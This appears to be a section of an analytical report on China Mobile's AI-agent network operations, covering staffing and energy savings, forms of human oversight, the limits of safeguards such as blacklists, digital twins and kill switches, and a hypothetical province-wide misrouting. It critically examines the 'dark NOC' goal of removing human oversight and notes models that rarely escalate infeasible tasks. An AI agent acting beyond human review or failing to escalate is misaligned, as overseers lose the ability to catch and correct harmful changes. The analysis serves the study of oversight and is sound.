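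The deployment in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang, also still needed many staff. In 2023 more than 100 maintenance engineers there used the system every day to deal with radio faults. They closed over 8,000 tickets a month across about 20,000 sites, or around 80 per engineer. These figures show that the software worked at the scale of a large city, but not that it produced a saving, because TM Forum doesn't say how many tickets an engineer closed before.

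None of this has visibly reduced staff numbers. China Mobile had 451,830 employees at the end of 2023 and 461,345 at the end of 2025. Technical staff rose from 38.8% to 40.2% of the total, an increase of about 10,000 people. The company dismissed only 2,073 employees in 2025, for any reason.

The saving can still be real, because the number of 5G base stations grew by 43% over the same two years, from 1.94 million to 2.77 million, and without automation the company might have needed more staff to run them. It may also have moved people to other work or used fewer contractors, who are not in the headcount. A person-year saved is therefore best understood as work that employees no longer have to do, rather than a job cut.

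### Repair time

If every repair became 30% faster, a Guangdong backhaul repair would take 21 to 70 minutes instead of 30 to 100. The average could also fall by 30% if only some repairs became faster. If 100 faults each took an hour to repair and software learned to fix 30 of them almost instantly, the average would fall by about 30%, but customers affected by the other 70 would wait as long as before. To rule this out, China Mobile would have to publish repair times by type of fault.

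The 30% improvement is also not unusual. TM Forum sees gains of roughly that size across the industry, according to the summary on ovr.news, although the Indonesian operator Telkomsel achieved only 6% in a trial. The 25% from the cross-domain pilot may be more impressive, because several teams have to work out whose equipment caused these faults.

### Electricity and money

China Mobile saves electricity mainly by putting base stations to sleep when traffic is low. In Henan, an agent that controls this saved 400 million kWh in 2025, according to the sustainability report. The 8 billion kWh that Li reported would average about 260 million kWh for each of the 31 provincial companies, so the figure is plausible.

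The saving attributed to the programme would be more than half of the 15 billion kWh that China Mobile says it saved in 2025 from all measures. The company bought 65.3 billion kWh of electricity that year. Consumption was still up from 61.1 billion kWh in 2023 because the network and data centres grew. The savings depend on an estimate of what the equipment would otherwise have used, so electricity bills alone cannot confirm them.

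The growth in the programme's reported electricity savings is less convincing. They rose by about 4 billion kWh, to 8 billion, in the nine months to March 2026, while the company's total savings rose by only 3.4 billion kWh between 2024 and 2025. China Mobile may have begun attributing more of its savings to the programme, or the earlier figure may have covered a shorter period.

The electricity savings are probably worth more than the labour savings. China Mobile values its total electricity savings at CNY 9.6 billion, or about CNY 0.64 per kWh. At that rate, 8 billion kWh are worth about CNY 5.2 billion a year. At an assumed CNY 300,000 per employee per year, 6,000 person-years are worth CNY 1.8 billion. The two add up to CNY 7 billion, which is about 5% of the CNY 140 billion that China Mobile spent on operations and maintenance in 2021 and less than 1% of its total operating expenses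 of about CNY 900 billion in 2025.

The Nokia project saves far less, at $7 million a year, or under four cents for each of the 190 million subscribers in Guangdong, Beijing and Fujian. That saving came from an assistant for engineers, in a phase that ended in 2023 and that TM Forum links to Level 3. China Mobile hoped to reach Level 4 with the next phase, in which the software writes configuration instructions itself.

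All these amounts are gross. China Mobile has not deducted the cost of developing the models, running them and adapting them for each province, so the net saving is unknown.

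## Human oversight and reliability

China Mobile saves labour when software handles some faults without its staff. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a paper from an alliance led by mobile operators, says the operator remains accountable for every action its agents initiate. How much control staff have over those actions depends on when they get involved.

Under approval, which engineers call "human in the loop", the software proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it. China Mobile's planning tool for its backbone network works this way. Under supervision, or "human on the loop", the software acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. Under goal-setting, people decide in advance what the software should achieve and what it must not do, and they hear about a fault only if the software can't handle it.

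An operator can use approval, supervision and goal-setting in the same network. NGMN's Level 4 target for fault management is mostly goal-setting, but it keeps approval or supervision for high-risk steps. For example, changing the routes on a hundred routers might need approval, while moving one base station's traffic to a backup link might not. In Guangdong, the software reroutes traffic by itself, which is supervision if an engineer is watching at the time and goal-setting if not.

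### The dark NOC and the people who remain

China Mobile researcher Lingli Deng told TM Forum that Level 5 may never reach operators' production networks, because operators will not be willing to remove people from service delivery and quality assurance. She thinks it may be achievable only in a technical sense, and that whether an operator adopts it will depend on that operator's policy. Her view rules out a network without people but is compatible with all three forms of oversight, since people still set the limits under goal-setting.

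The dark NOC goes further and, according to TM Forum's case study, eliminates the need for human oversight of critical functions. Taken literally, this conflicts with Deng's view. It also conflicts with 3GPP's rule that human-reviewed decisions take priority, because people can't review decisions they don't see. But the same case study gives a milder aim of coming as close as possible to eliminating manual intervention. An engineer can oversee a repair without intervening in it, so this aim is compatible with Deng's view.

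"Dark" describes the staffing of a particular network operations centre (NOC), not who has authority over the network. A local centre can be empty while engineers elsewhere oversee several such centres. George Malim, the editor of Agile Telco (2026), expects something like this, with people moving to higher-level centres. But he thinks a truly dark NOC is a long way off, because few operators are ready to rely on agents alone and people still have to handle non-routine work. According to NGMN, Luke Ibbetson, Vodafone's head of research and development, also named appropriate human oversight as a condition for deploying agents faster.

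China Mobile still needs people in emergencies. According to its sustainability report, the company monitors its whole network around the clock from a centralised system and responded to more than 8,000 emergency incidents in 2025. After Typhoon Kajiki damaged the network in Hainan, the company sent 321 technical specialists from other provinces.

For routine work, however, the company says it aims to reduce human involvement. Guo writes that agents must be able to complete tasks without human intervention. When China Mobile released OpenAN in June 2026, Xinhua reported that the company wanted to move gradually from human-machine collaboration to operations driven by data and cooperating agents. Deng's remarks came about three years earlier, and the company may have become more willing to leave people out since then.

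### What each safeguard can catch

A2A-T, the protocol that China Mobile's agents are meant to use to communicate with each other, has a security extension with a blacklist and authorisation for high-risk operations. It is meant to prevent mistakes such as one agent asking another to shut down a core router. But a blacklist stops only listed operations, and bad reroutes would be hard to list because rerouting is routine and the command for a wrong route looks much like the command for a right one. Xinhua does not specify whether a person or another program grants the authorisation. The extension applies to messages between agents, so it may not help when an agent changes equipment in its own domain. NGMN recommends a stricter approach, in which each agent gets only the permissions it needs for a task and loses them when the task ends.

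Running OpenAN on the operator's own servers (private deployment) gives an attacker on the internet fewer ways to read or alter the agents' messages. It doesn't prevent errors by agents inside the network or remove the risk that the software was compromised before installation. NGMN warns about poisoned training data and malicious code in the supply chain.

Small models and knowledge graphs help guard against invented answers. A lookup in the graph will expose the error if a large model names a router that doesn't exist, but not if it identifies the wrong one of two real routers as the cause of a fault. China Mobile and ZTE tested a combination of a knowledge graph and a large model on more than 30,000 base stations in two districts of Beijing, and ZTE (2026) reports that it located the root cause with more than 90% accuracy. That is useful, but up to one diagnosis in ten was wrong. A wrong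 diagnosis may only waste a technician's trip, but customers can lose service if the software reroutes traffic based on it.

A digital twin can catch a harmful change before it reaches the network. In Guo's design, the agent tests its commands on the twin and sends them to the equipment automatically if the test shows no problem. *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture for AI-driven Network Operations* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with a co-author from China Mobile, also combines agents with a twin. But the twin and the diagnosis may depend on the same data. If the network map is out of date, the agent can choose a wrong path, and that path can pass the test on the twin for the same reason.

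Simulation also takes time and is sometimes wrong. ZTE built a digital twin that predicts the surge of signalling messages when a core network moves its work to another data centre. Its predictions were 92% accurate, and an assessment took up to 18 minutes instead of an average of four hours. ZTE aims to repair core network faults in under 15 minutes, so a simulation like this suits a planned change better than an outage.

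Provincial pilots expose common errors and limit the damage they cause. China Mobile ran its systems in Guangdong and Zhejiang for over a year before it began copying them nationwide, but a year in two provinces may include few rare faults. Each province also adapts the models with its own data, so the system a new province installs differs slightly from the one tested in the pilot. NGMN adds that an agent that keeps learning may later fail a test it once passed. It suggests starting agents under human supervision and giving them more freedom as their record improves.

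### A wrong route across a province

Suppose the system that collects data from a province's base stations fails at night. The base stations still work, but the management system loses contact with hundreds of them at once. An agent groups the alarms, wrongly identifies a healthy router as their common cause and moves the province's traffic to other routers, which cannot carry it all.

Most of the safeguards would do little in this case. The knowledge graph would confirm that the router exists and serves those base stations. The blacklist would help only if it covered routing changes of this size. A simulation might predict the overload, but it would need current traffic figures, and the system that supplies them has failed. Private deployment is irrelevant. A pilot would have revealed the problem only if something similar had happened during it.

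Requiring approval is the best chance of preventing the damage. ZTE's design requires a second, manual review for high-risk operations, such as changing parameters in bulk across several domains. A routing change for a whole province should qualify if the agent submits it as one change, but if it is split into several hundred repairs, each may be too small to trigger a review. An engineer who reviews the change sees the alarms as the software has grouped them, with one marked as the cause. The engineer would have to question that diagnosis in the middle of the night, while hundreds of base stations appear to be down.

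NGMN proposes a kill switch for use once a change is under way. Engineers can trigger it by hand, or it can trigger automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. It shuts the agents down in an orderly way and saves their logs, but it doesn't return traffic to its old routes. Someone needs a record of those routes to do that, and Guangdong's system records them whenever it switches a path.

With working data, software could detect the overload and begin restoring the routes within minutes, because Guangdong's system receives traffic figures every minute. An engineer would probably take longer, since even an ordinary backhaul ticket used to take Guangdong's experts 45 minutes on average. China Mobile also uses models that detect abnormal routes and issue warnings automatically, but these may not cover a change inside a province, because the sustainability report describes them as part of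 the network's border security.

If a faulty routing change also cuts the management connection to the routers, neither people nor software can restore the routes remotely. Facebook had a similar failure in October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command disconnected its data centres. A program that should have blocked the command had a bug, and engineers had to travel to the data centres because they had lost remote access. The outage lasted about six hours. An engineer issued the command, not an AI agent, but the case shows that a safeguard and the means of recovery can fail in the same incident.

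Overload alarms and customer complaints would alert staff to a problem, but it would be harder to recognise that the agent had caused it, because the new alarms would look like the original fault spreading. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the underlying problem. Automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly, and to take over in the hardest cases, which they no longer practise enough to handle well.

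NGMN notes that engineers would need dashboards to instruct agents, approve their decisions or intervene, and that many of these dashboards do not exist yet. It also finds that current industry frameworks do not adequately cover how engineers receive escalated cases and override an agent's decisions.

### Whether automation makes the network more reliable

One argument for automation is that people make mistakes. Yao Yuan, who manages China Mobile's autonomous network project, told TM Forum that the many manual steps in activating a backhaul connection made errors more likely. ZTE describes a similar problem with changes to the transport network, which involved many manual steps and took an average of 13.9 hours. A mistake on one of the network's core rings could cut off many base stations.

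ZTE's agent for network changes plans, simulates and carries out each change, then monitors the result, in under three hours on average. ZTE claims that the agent "completely prevents" human errors. Even if that is true, changes can still fail because the software can produce a bad plan. Operators may also make more changes if each one takes less time. If an operator made twice as many, the failure rate would have to fall by more than half to reduce the number of faults.

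China Mobile also reports faster repairs, and a shorter outage is an improvement whatever caused it. The best evidence of fewer errors comes from a small ZTE pilot with China Mobile's Fujian company, which used a digital twin to plan radio adjustments for 800 base stations. The share of work orders that needed a second round of adjustment fell from 31.45% to 12.9%, which still left about one order in eight needing more work. The old process was evidently far from perfect, so it is fair to compare an agent with fallible engineers.

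Research on language models in network control gives reason for caution. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 139 groups of related papers on systems that interpret requests and make network decisions. In 50 of them, the researchers claimed their system was fast enough for its task, but only four backed the claim with measurements that matched it. In one of Li and colleagues' own tests, every decision met a ten-second limit when requests came one at a time, but none did when about five arrived each second and had to queue. A storm or power cut would produce such a queue just when customers most need quick repairs.

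Another test examined whether a model would flag that it had no good option. The model asked for a new option in 45 of 48 cases where a service request had no suitable one, but it escalated only four of 120 infeasible routes. A model that flags such problems in one task may therefore miss them in another, so an operator can't rely on an agent to ask for help. The review offers some support for China Mobile's approach of combining large models with other methods. All four well-supported speed claims came from systems that also used rules or exact calculation.

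A national rollout also creates a risk of shared failures. Having 31 provincial companies run their networks in their own ways was inefficient, but a bad procedure in one province usually stayed there. If all of them run the same software, one flaw can affect every province. Adapting the models locally reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the provinces still have some software in common. NGMN warns of another risk, that agents in different domains may work against each other if they have inconsistent information about the state of the network.

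Automation may also erode the skills that oversight depends on. ZTE promotes its copilots as a way for front-line staff to handle faults with less training and without back-office experts. That saves money, but those experts are the most likely to recognise a wrong diagnosis. China Mobile could maintain their skills with regular drills in which they diagnose faults without the software.

How these effects balance out depends on how often agents do harm, which the published figures don't measure. The figures cover diagnostic accuracy, simulation accuracy and the share of work orders that need a second round, but not how often agents take wrong actions on the live network, or how often engineers reverse those actions or overrule an agent beforehand. NGMN proposes measures such as the success rate of changes and the rate of false positives, but notes that the industry has not agreed on common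 indicators. The case studies from TM Forum and ZTE present successes, so they would be unlikely to include an outage caused by an agent.

### Company and state rules

China Mobile reviews the ethics of its algorithms throughout their development, under rules that cover risk assessment, prevention, supervision and responsibility. The review could in principle include the agents that run the network, but the measures in the company's sustainability report mostly concern content. They include checks on the data used to train models, controls on recommendation algorithms, and a filtering system that covers more than 7,000 keywords, which cannot stop an agent from choosing a wrong route.

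China Mobile reported no breaches of technology ethics in 2025, but this does not show how reliable its agents are, because misrouting traffic would be an engineering error rather than an ethical breach. The company has set up a research centre for AI safety governance, which works on standards, safety technology and testing. This testing could be useful for network agents, but the report does not mention network operations among the centre's tasks.

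ZTE says that China's interim measures on generative AI services and its Data Security Law require AI applications to be compliant, explainable and accountable, with fines of up to CNY 50 million. But the interim measures apply to services offered to the public, so they probably don't cover an agent used only by an operator's own staff. The Data Security Law governs how data is handled, not how traffic is routed. China Mobile also has protection plans for its critical information infrastructure, but the sustainability report presents them as security measures and does not explain which decisions an agent may take alone.

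China Mobile's rules for customer data are stricter. Following the example of bank vaults, the company requires more than one person to complete a key operation, and it controls and records every operation that involves customer information. The sustainability report describes this rule only for customer data. If the company applied it to routing changes above a certain size, an agent would need human approval before redirecting a whole province's traffic.
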